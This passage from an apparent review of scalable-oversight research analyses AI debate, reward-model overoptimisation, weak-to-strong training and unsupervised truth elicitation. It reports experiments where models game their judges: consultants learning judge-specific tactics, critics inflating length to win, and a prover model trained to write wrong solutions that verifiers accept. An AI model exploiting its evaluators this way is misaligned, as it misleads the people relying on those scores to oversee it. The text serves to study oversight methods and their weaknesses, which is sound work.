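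One of these gains, on a programming pair, shrank when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt. Consultancy's score rose, and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. They did not repeat this check on the logic puzzles. Their account of when debate helps is based on only five pairs, and they describe it as a hypothesis. Still, debate came out ahead in most of the experiment, which used neither hidden text nor a consultant forced to lie.

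All the judges were models, however, so Recchia and his colleagues' remark still holds. Two other experiments used human judges but not open consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. The 6.9-point gain after debate is the more useful result because it is measured against people's own earlier answers, so it doesn't depend on how good the consultant was.

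In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no private text. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy, again with assigned answers, made no significant difference.

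That increase is less impressive than it sounds, because the questions had two options and 57.6% is not far above guessing. People began below 50% because, by design, about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Anything that merely unsettled those beliefs would have moved their accuracy towards 50%. Debate may well have done more than unsettle them, but a control group that read something uninformative would help to show it.

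Model judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Did debate overfit to hidden text?

Researchers adapted their experiments to QuALITY. Short debates failed on it in 2022, and later teams kept the dataset but changed the debaters, the format and the help judges received. Radhakrishnan's plan was first to pick a task that seemed suitable for oversight research and work out what to do differently from earlier attempts. But adaptive overfitting is unlikely to explain the gain, because Kenton and colleagues found the same advantage on other tasks with hidden text, using different models.

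There is better evidence that debate's benefit depends on hidden text. The quotations account for much of the benefit, and debate's advantage over an unaided judge mostly vanished on tasks with nothing to quote. The comparison is not entirely fair to debate, since a judge who can see the whole problem already scores higher without debate and has less room to improve.

The two versions of GPQA come closest to a controlled test, because the questions are the same and only one version has an explanation hidden from the judge. But that explanation also gives the debaters the right answer. If debate works better with it, this could be because the judge gets trustworthy quotations or because the honest debater knows more. Running the debates with the explanation but without the quotation check would help separate these two causes.

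Hidden text is still a reasonable place to start. The experimenters know exactly what the judge lacks and can measure how well it does with none of the text and with all of it. The judge is also unlikely to know the answer already, which was the problem with Bowman and colleagues' MMLU questions. Radhakrishnan thought that tests based on a capability gap would probably be more relevant in the end, but that tests based on an information gap were more likely to work with 2023 models and might involve similar dynamics.

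Some real supervisors have less access to information than the models they supervise. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues give the example of summarising long documents or records of a coding agent's actions. Someone with an hour to review ten thousand actions can't read them all, but two models could point to the entries that matter, and software could confirm that those entries exist. The experiments on QuALITY are fairly direct evidence about this kind of work. They are harder than the real task in one respect, because the judge can't read the text around a quoted line, as a reviewer with the record could. But a QuALITY story is in plain English and contains everything needed to answer the question, while a reviewer may need to be a programmer to understand a line in the record.

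## Using one judge for training, tuning and testing

In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, debate helped some model judges and harmed others on the same questions. Many oversight experiments use only one judge, and researchers often give it several jobs:

1. The judge supplies the reward during training. The model learns to write whatever the judge scores highly, including answers the judge is wrong about, so the judge's approval can rise faster than the quality of the answers.
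2. The judge picks the best of several answers or prompts. No weights change, but the winner tends to be one that the judge overrates.
3. Researchers fine-tune the judge on the dataset they will test it on. It may learn habits of that dataset, such as how often a consultant is right, and so score higher than a judge that is new to it.
4. The judge gives the final score. This is harmless if the judge has done nothing else. If it also supplied the reward or picked the prompts, its mistakes can count as successes.

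The harm from reusing a judge depends on what the final score measures. Some papers report how often the judge approves of a model's answers, so the score rises when the judge approves wrong answers by mistake. Debate researchers usually report how often the judge's verdict matches the ground truth. Fooling the judge doesn't raise that score, and when two copies of a model debate, both sides become more persuasive together. But the debaters may still have learned to present evidence in the way this judge follows best, and another judge might reach the right verdict less often from the same speeches.

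### Training debaters at New York University

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used one model, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, for all four jobs. The debates were about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Arnesen had posted preliminary results two months earlier in *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024).

The standard GPT-4-Turbo was a poor source of rewards. The team wanted a probability for each answer, but the model's probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 whether or not it was right. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 that a judge would score by answering 50% every time. The model also agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they argued for the right answer in only half of the cases.

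The team therefore fine-tuned the judge on the verdicts of human judges from two earlier projects about QuALITY. In the preliminary report, this lowered the Brier score to 0.17 and raised accuracy from 69% to 74%. For the final test, the team removed questions whose stories appeared in the training transcripts, so the judge could not have memorised the answers. This left 433 questions. The judge did learn that consultants are right about half the time, which is a quirk of these experiments. That made consultancy a tougher baseline, as the team intended.

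Fine-tuning the judge seems to have mattered a great deal for consultancy. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo without fine-tuning, and their judge became less accurate as consultants improved. It agreed with the strongest consultants 80 to 92% of the time. The preliminary report found that the fine-tuned judge's accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. Some of consultancy's apparent weakness may therefore have come from the judge.

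### What debate added

In the preliminary experiments, each side made one speech without seeing the other's. The team built sixteen debaters by combining four models with four settings of best-of-N, in which a model writes N speeches and a judge picks the strongest. GPT-4-Turbo again picked the speeches. The final judge was more accurate when the debaters were more skilful.

The team then tried a baseline called double consultancy. Two consultants that never trained against an opponent argue for different answers, and the judge reads both arguments together. Accuracy was about the same as in debate (p = 0.38) and rose with the models' skill in nearly the same way. The gain seemed to come from reading both sides, which doesn't require debate training.

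For the final paper, the team switched to Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and added a second speech so that the debaters could answer each other. At each turn in training, the debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the reward was the judge's confidence in its side at the end of the debate. Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants also convinced the judge more often after training, 50% of the time instead of 36%. But the judge did not become more accurate as the consultants grew more skilled, even when it read two of them side by side.

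The preliminary report found no trend specific to debate, but the final paper did. The final paper's average accuracies across all stages of training suggest that debate itself contributed little.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who is right half the time | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% |
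| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounted for seven of the nine percentage points between a single consultant and a debate. The remaining two are the least certain, because one model's accuracy on 433 questions has a standard error of about two points, though averaging over several versions of the model reduces this error.

Rebuttal doesn't explain those two points, since the judge was just as accurate when each debater made only one speech. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that facing an opponent in training discourages models from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories than they had at the start. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that change was barely significant. Almost everything the consultants quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

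The team also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, without fine-tuning it. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned tactics that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

The 0.98 correlation is encouraging for debate, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the two judges ranked the debaters alike, but not that GPT-4o became more accurate as the debaters improved. And if win rates climb steadily during training, the correlation will be high even if the second judge favors the later debaters much less than the first does.

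### How approval and quality come apart

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when researchers optimise a model against an imperfect judge, in this case a reward model. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's preferences. Then they optimised a language model to score well with a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

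The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, where the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward of the chosen answers follows this formula:

gold reward = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would usually write. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constant *a* sets how fast true quality rises at first, and *b* sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain.

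For illustration, if *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, gold reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), or about 1.67, which corresponds to picking the best of about 43 answers.

| Answers to choose from | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 |

The answer picked from 1,000 using the proxy is worse than the one picked from ten, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. Someone who saw only that score would have no reason to stop at 43 answers. Gao and colleagues worked out the form of their equation from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

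If random noise in the proxy is normally distributed, it can't produce this fall by itself. Selection favours lucky answers, as it favoured lucky variants in the example of twenty protocols, but true quality keeps rising. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Testing on more questions with the same judge would not reveal this quirk.

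The formula's constants vary from one setting to another. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried best-of-N in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the author and a weaker open model as the judge. As N rose to 20, accuracy fell on programming problems but rose by about 20 points on visual puzzles. The fall on programming disappeared when the judge also read comments from a critic. The main experiments used only 28 questions across three subjects, but they show that even 20 samples can be too many. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which compares reward hacking through training, selection and prompts, warns against fitting one law to experiments with different tasks and evaluators.

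### Overoptimisation in newer work

The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), which Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, also described this kind of training well. The New York University team used a variant of direct preference optimisation.

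More data makes a proxy safer to optimise against, but the improvement is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best attainable gain grew roughly in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, the 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, grows only with log *M*. The slow growth is more certain than the exact curve, because log *M* fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well as √(log *M*).

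Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used a weaker Gemini model as the judge to reward a stronger one during training on mathematics problems, but measured accuracy with an answer key. Without a critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although the reward kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. This stability matters more than the extra two points, because people without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

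The debate protocol needed some tuning to this judge. The judge favoured long critiques, so in early runs the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues stopped this with word limits and expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A judge with a different bias might need a different restraint.

Choosing prompts with a judge carries a similar risk. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0% by finding wording that the judge scored highly. The improvement was false, but the score alone did not show this. The researchers also tuned a judge to agree with people, but it fit the ten tuning cases rather than human judgement in general.

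### Judges that make the same mistakes

An obvious check is to score the finished model with a second judge. How much this reveals depends on whether the two judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts a share *p* of wrong answers, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*. Then, among the wrong answers that the first judge accepts,

share the second judge also accepts = *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*)

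If both judges accept 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, the second judge will reject 80% of the wrong answers that the first accepts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will reject only 40%. Both judges look equally good on ordinary answers, but training against the first produces more of the answers it misjudges.

Models from the same family often share an architecture and much of their training data, so they are likely to share mistakes. Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that model judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. If a developer trains a model against one judge and tests it with another from the same family, both judges may therefore inflate its score in the same way. The New York University team's two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, come from the same company, so the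 second may not have been very independent of the first.

Many oversight experiments draw their models from one family. In all five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debaters and the judge came from the same family, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and the model it supervised had similar architectures and training data, and that people overseeing a superhuman model might fail in different ways. They add that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make the similarity realistic. Gao and colleagues also used related gold and proxy models, and they warn that correlations between reward models might keep their results from applying elsewhere. Their gold model could not detect a mistake that it shared with a proxy.

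### Gains that survived a new judge

Scores often hold up when the judge changes. *How2Everything* (2026) used reinforcement learning on how-to instructions, with a purpose-built judge called How2Judge, and then scored the models again with judges from OpenAI and Google.

| Model trained | Gain under How2Judge | Gain under GPT-5 | Gain under Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
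| Qwen3 8B | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

All six gains remained under a new judge, but five were smaller. On average, the gain was about 86% of the original under GPT-5 and about 71% under Gemini. The difference could be due to overfitting to How2Judge, but the judges also differ in strictness. Gemini scored all three models much lower before training, so its gains were smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the models' starting scores.

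*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned an agent's prompts with judges from one provider, then rescored twelve held-out tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, from another. The improvement was 0.069 under the original judges and 0.129 under Claude. Twelve tasks are too few to draw strong conclusions from the difference, but there is no sign that the gain depended on the original judges. However, the original judges were more lenient than Claude when the researchers compared both with a person's labels.

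Human judges are a more demanding test because they don't share a model's architecture or training. Khan and colleagues used a model judge to pick persuasive speeches, yet debate helped their human judges as much as their model judges, by 28 points. A gain that large among people probably didn't come from a quirk of the model judge. However, both kinds of judge relied on quotations from a hidden story, and changing the judge doesn't remove that quirk of the experiment.

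Training on a model judge's feedback can help people too. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) trained a model to write correct solutions that small verifier models would accept. As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking this model's solutions. They became worse at checking those of a second model, which had learned to write wrong solutions that the verifiers would accept. People and small models evidently share some weaknesses, so a human judge is not completely independent of a model judge.

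### How far the debate-training result depends on its judge

Arnesen and colleagues tuned their method with the same judge they used to test it. They compared several learning rates and several ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward, and chose the settings whose debaters won more often. Because they didn't choose settings by accuracy, and the rewards never depended on which answer was correct, adaptive overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the 4-point rise.

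The models may have overfitted to the particular judge used. The consultants probably did, since their success carried over poorly to GPT-4o. The debaters' success carried over well, and their heavier use of quotations should help almost any judge who can't read the story.

Nobody has yet shown that the rise in accuracy holds with a different judge. Researchers could test this by giving the debates from before and after training to people and to models from other families, and checking whether those judges are also about four points more accurate on the later debates. If they are, the debaters have learned something generally useful about arguing over a story the judge can't read. Testing whether it would also help a judge who can read everything but still can't follow the argument would require a different task.

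## Weak-to-strong training methods across tasks

Researchers use debate to improve the supervisor's verdicts, but in weak-to-strong training they train the strong model on the supervisor's flawed verdicts and rely on it to outperform the supervisor. Burns and colleagues introduced the approach at OpenAI using pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

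For each task, the training data was split in half. A small model, the teacher, learned from the true labels in the first half and then labelled the second half. A larger model, the student, learned from the teacher's labels. Another copy of the larger model learned from the true labels, and its performance was the ceiling for calculating performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes.

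They did this in three settings:

- The language tasks came from 22 datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The team turned them all into yes-or-no questions, with roughly equal numbers of each answer.
- In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move in a position.
- In reward modelling, the model had to predict which of two responses a person preferred, using OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT.

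Plain training on the weak labels nearly always produced a student better than its teacher, but the gain varied a lot. On language tasks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, it was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when the teacher was not much smaller than the student. In reward modelling, it was usually about 10%.

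### Three methods for three settings

The team's best method on language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for sticking to its own answer:

loss = (1 − *α*) × CE(student's prediction, teacher's label) + *α* × CE(student's prediction, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the target. The student's own answer is its prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and *α* sets how much weight that answer gets. This is equivalent to training the student towards a blend of the two answers.

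Suppose the teacher assigns a statement a 40% chance of being true and the student assigns it 80%, which rounds to 1. Plain training pulls the student towards 40%. With *α* at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1, or 70%. With *α* at 0.75, the target is 85%, so training makes the student more confident in its own answer, which helps if that answer is right and does harm otherwise.

Burns and colleagues raised *α* gradually over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

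Bootstrapping was the best method in chess. A small model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labels new puzzles for an even larger one, and so on. The experiments used two intermediate models between the first teacher and the final student.

For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues used unsupervised generative fine-tuning. Before the student saw any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations in the dataset, including the responses people had disliked. They left out the preferences, so this training did not directly reveal the correct labels. The extra training raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though they also gave it to the ceiling model. They acknowledge that it could have leaked some useful information, because some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models.

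| | Language tasks | Chess | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Large gain for large students | No result given | No result given |
| Bootstrapping | Small gain | Clear gain | No gain |
| Generative fine-tuning | No result given | No result given | Gain of 10 to 20 points |

### Moving a method to another setting

Bootstrapping is the only one of the three methods with results in every setting, though the experiments outside chess were preliminary. The team has a sensible explanation for the results: in chess, plain training recovered less of the gap as the student grew, so several small steps worked better than one big one. On the other tasks, a larger gap did not reduce PGR, so there was less reason to split it into steps.

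The confidence loss is hard to apply to chess because of how it rounds the student's predictions. In each batch, the team set the threshold so that exactly half of the predictions counted as "yes". This relies on knowing that half of the correct answers are "yes", and it is practical only when there are few possible answers. The balancing made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but it helped significantly in a few cases. The team also saw negative results from confidence losses when one answer was much more common than the other, or when they left out the balancing. They give no figures for these failures, so it is hard to tell how much of the jump to 80% needed balanced data.

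An appendix lists ten other approaches, few of which helped consistently. Training only on the labels the teacher was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80% accurate. Some simpler confidence losses looked promising when the team trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen model, but did less well than the main confidence loss when the whole model was trained. Burns and colleagues did not fully tune each approach, and they say some might still work.

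The chess results also show a limitation of PGR, which compares the student with its teacher and not with its own performance before training. The GPT-4 family was pretrained on many chess games and could already solve some puzzles. Some students with very weak teachers ended up worse than the same model with no training on puzzles, but such a student can still have a positive PGR if it beats its teacher.

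### True labels during development

When the teacher is much weaker than the student, the student can start to lose accuracy before it has seen all the training data once. "Cheating" by using the true labels to stop training at peak accuracy added 15 points of PGR on language tasks and about 5 points in reward modelling.

For their main results, Burns and colleagues did not use true labels to decide when to stop training. On language tasks, they stopped when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out examples, and in the other two settings they did not stop early. The confidence loss made the stopping point matter less, which would help a supervisor who has no true labels. For large gaps between teacher and student, stopping on the true labels instead of the weak ones raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 points under plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

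The team used the true labels to choose settings and decide which ideas to keep, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. According to an appendix, they tuned the settings only on smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets.

This makes adaptive overfitting an unlikely explanation for the rise from 25% to nearly 80%. The largest student was the held-out GPT-4, and eight datasets can't by themselves lift the median of 22. The separate value of *α* for the largest students could still have been chosen after looking at their results, although a trend among the smaller models could also have suggested it.

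Overfitting is harder to guard against when it comes from choosing a different method for each setting. The team had the correct answers, so they knew that bootstrapping suited chess and generative fine-tuning suited reward modelling. Someone supervising a superhuman model on a new task would have to pick a method without them, and the wrong choice might do nothing or make the student worse. The summary figure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows the best method for each setting, so it gives a more optimistic picture than any single method would.

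### EleutherAI's follow-up

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open-source research group, repeated the experiment with public models. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B, a model sixteen times larger. The team used the same 22 language datasets plus a few others, and dropped four on which every model was almost perfect. The Llama student outperformed its Qwen teacher on all 21 remaining datasets.

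Improving on plain training was much harder. The researchers tried retraining a fresh student on the first student's labels, changing the loss, and using simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activations to correct or remove bad labels, but none of these consistently helped. They suggest that plain training may already draw out most of what the strong model knows about these tasks.

The confidence loss, the most promising variant, beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each dataset were a coin toss, at least that many wins would happen only about 1% of the time. But two tests that also account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so its wins were probably small compared with some of its losses.

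This is consistent with the original result. EleutherAI estimated where their models would fall on the original graph and found that the confidence loss had little effect there either. By their rule of thumb that compute grows with the square of model size, their student had about 256 times its teacher's compute. In the original result, the confidence loss made a big difference when the student had about ten million times its teacher's compute.

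EleutherAI also concludes that using these methods in practice would require a validation set, with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision, to check that the student has learned the right thing. This set could also help in choosing a method, but it would be hard to get for tasks that people can't judge.

### Later replications and unfamiliar data

Other teams have found mixed results for the confidence loss. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) used a light version (*α* = 0.2) and got a slight improvement. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) applied it to tasks about model trustworthiness, where performance tended to worsen as *α* rose from 0 to 1. That study could not use the loss on its privacy task, which involved writing free text.

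*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods when the teacher had to label unfamiliar data. For example, a teacher trained on images from some hospitals labeled images from others. The table shows PGR. The figure for plain training on ImageNet is calculated from the accuracies.

| Task and student | Plain training | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping |
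|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, familiar images | 61% | 68% | 55% |
| Three image datasets, unfamiliar images | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| Amazon reviews, familiar, Llama 8B | 31% | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon reviews, familiar, Qwen 7B | 53% | 27% | 36% |
| Amazon reviews, unfamiliar, Llama 8B | 11% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Amazon reviews, unfamiliar, Qwen 7B | 30% | 18% | 33% |
| Amazon reviews, unfamiliar, Qwen 14B | 50% | 48% | 39% |

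Bootstrapping was the worst of the three methods on familiar images and the best on unfamiliar ones. On Amazon reviews, the confidence loss did worse than plain training in all five comparisons, though never by more than 0.6 points of accuracy, and the gap between teacher and ceiling was small in most of them. Some of these comparisons used familiar reviews, so unfamiliar data can't fully explain the result. The students were also not much larger than their teachers, and Burns and colleagues had found the loss slightly harmful in such cases.

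Unfamiliar data hurt plain training as well. When Jeon and colleagues corrupted ImageNet images in 19 ways, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the corruptions. This problem is different from developers tuning a method to one dataset, because even the baseline fails.

Le and colleagues used the confidence loss to train the student that had a PGR of 1,537.5%. On a second dataset about harmlessness, this student did slightly worse than its weak teacher.

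Results on tasks with longer answers are less encouraging. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models' solutions to grade-school problems. Under the paper's theoretical assumptions, training directly on weak models' outputs leaves an error that more data can't remove. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), training a chain of models, from a weak model through GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o-mini, reduced but did not eliminate the final model's loss of accuracy.

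Most of these papers use the older methods as baselines for a new method. Their researchers had less reason to tune the baselines carefully, so a poor score for the confidence loss may be partly due to poor settings. None of the papers repeated the original experiment at its largest gap, where the confidence loss had worked best.

### Easy-to-avoid imitation

Burns and colleagues describe two important differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models. Both affect the whole set-up, so they could inflate results even if nobody had tuned anything. Moving a method from language tasks to chess doesn't test for this effect, because both tasks use the same kind of teacher and student.

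One difference between weak-to-strong experiments and human supervision of future models is imitation saliency, or how easily the student can copy its teacher. A future model that has read a vast amount of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, mistakes included. Strong models today have had no similar training in predicting weak models. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did.

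The team tested this by adding the teacher's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match its teacher perfectly by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% under plain training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks but lost most of its advantage.

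This is strong evidence that the gains depend on imitation being difficult. It doesn't show how much of the gain would remain in a realistic case, since future models won't be given their supervisor's answer in every question. Researchers could make the added answer match the teacher's label only 60, 70 or 80% of the time and see how quickly the gain falls.

How much a student improves on its teacher also depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. In another experiment, the team changed true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as a weak model's. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels, because they could not predict which ones were wrong. When the team instead built teachers whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, the student barely improved on them. Human mistakes are probably more predictable than random ones, but nobody knows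 how closely they resemble a weak model's.

### Pretraining leakage

The other difference is pretraining leakage, which the AlexNet experiment avoids. AlexNet scored 56.6%, and the student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%. That experiment used only plain training, but Jeon and colleagues later used the same pair of models on ImageNet (the first row of their table). The confidence loss added about seven points of PGR there, so it can help without leakage, but much less than the 55 points it added on language tasks with GPT-4.

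In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of partly trained versions of two families of language models. The models began to outperform their weak teachers only as pretraining progressed. This would happen if the models were learning general concepts that the weak labels could draw out, as Yao and colleagues believe, or if they were gradually reading more text similar to the test questions. Removing only the text similar to the test questions from the pretraining data would separate these explanations.

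### How much of the gain is overfitting?

Burns and colleagues selected their methods using true labels, but their largest gain persisted on a model and many datasets they had kept out of development. Chance and repeated testing therefore probably explain little of that gain.

Several quirks of the experiments could have helped the methods. The language tasks had two equally common answers, the strong models had probably seen similar questions, and the students were bad at copying their supervisors. Only the last has been tested directly on the language tasks, and almost all of the gain disappeared when the team made copying easy. The methods may still be useful for supervisors whose mistakes are hard to predict, but a student that can predict its supervisor's mistakes will need more than a confidence loss.

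## Eliciting truth without labels on convenient datasets

Weak-to-strong training may fail when the student can predict its supervisor's mistakes. One way to avoid this is unsupervised elicitation, in which researchers try to get a model's best judgement of what is true without a supervisor or any correct labels. They assume that the model learned a great deal in pretraining that its answers don't always reflect.

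Researchers test these methods, like other oversight methods, on datasets with known answers. Truth may be easier to find in these datasets than in the cases where people would need the methods.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) a year before Burns's work on weak-to-strong training. CCS looks for truth in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text.

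1. The researchers turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. They run the model on both and record its activations.
3. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word itself.
4. They fit a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. The number is supposed to be the probability that the statement is true.

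Fitting the probe means minimising this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. The loss for the two statements about cats works out as follows.

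| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe that assigns a high probability to "cats are mammals" has the same loss as one that assigns an equally high probability to "cats are not mammals", so someone still has to decide after training which end of the scale means "true".

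Burns, Ye and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models. Asking the models directly, and adjusting their answers to split evenly between the two options, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For one model, this lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A method for catching a model that gives false answers despite representing the truth internally should behave roughly this way. However, most of the other models were hardly affected. Starting the prompt with correct answers also had a similar effect, so the absurd answers may only have confused the model.

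The experiments relied on correct labels in two ways. The researchers balanced the datasets so that both answers were equally common, and they decided which end of the scale meant "true" by checking which gave the higher test accuracy. With 400 test questions, that choice would add about two points to the accuracy of even a probe that guessed at random, so it may account for some of the four-point lead. They describe a way to make the choice without labels, but only in principle.

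### Why consistency does not single out truth

CCS assumes that few features of a model's activations behave like truth, in that they take opposite values for a statement and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy CCS's loss perfectly.

Let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. For a probe with *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*, the first term of the loss is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]², which is zero. The second term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. This probe has the lowest possible loss, but its output depends only on whether the question has an even or odd number of letters.

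The proof doesn't show that training would produce such a probe. A simple probe can pick up only what is easy to read from the activations, and if truth is the most prominent feature, CCS may find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what happens when another feature is more prominent.

They took film reviews that CCS had classified well and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a less silly version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. (They may instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one earlier in the prompt, as the paper acknowledges.)

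In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question. Earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies while doing well on other topics. The probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting values.

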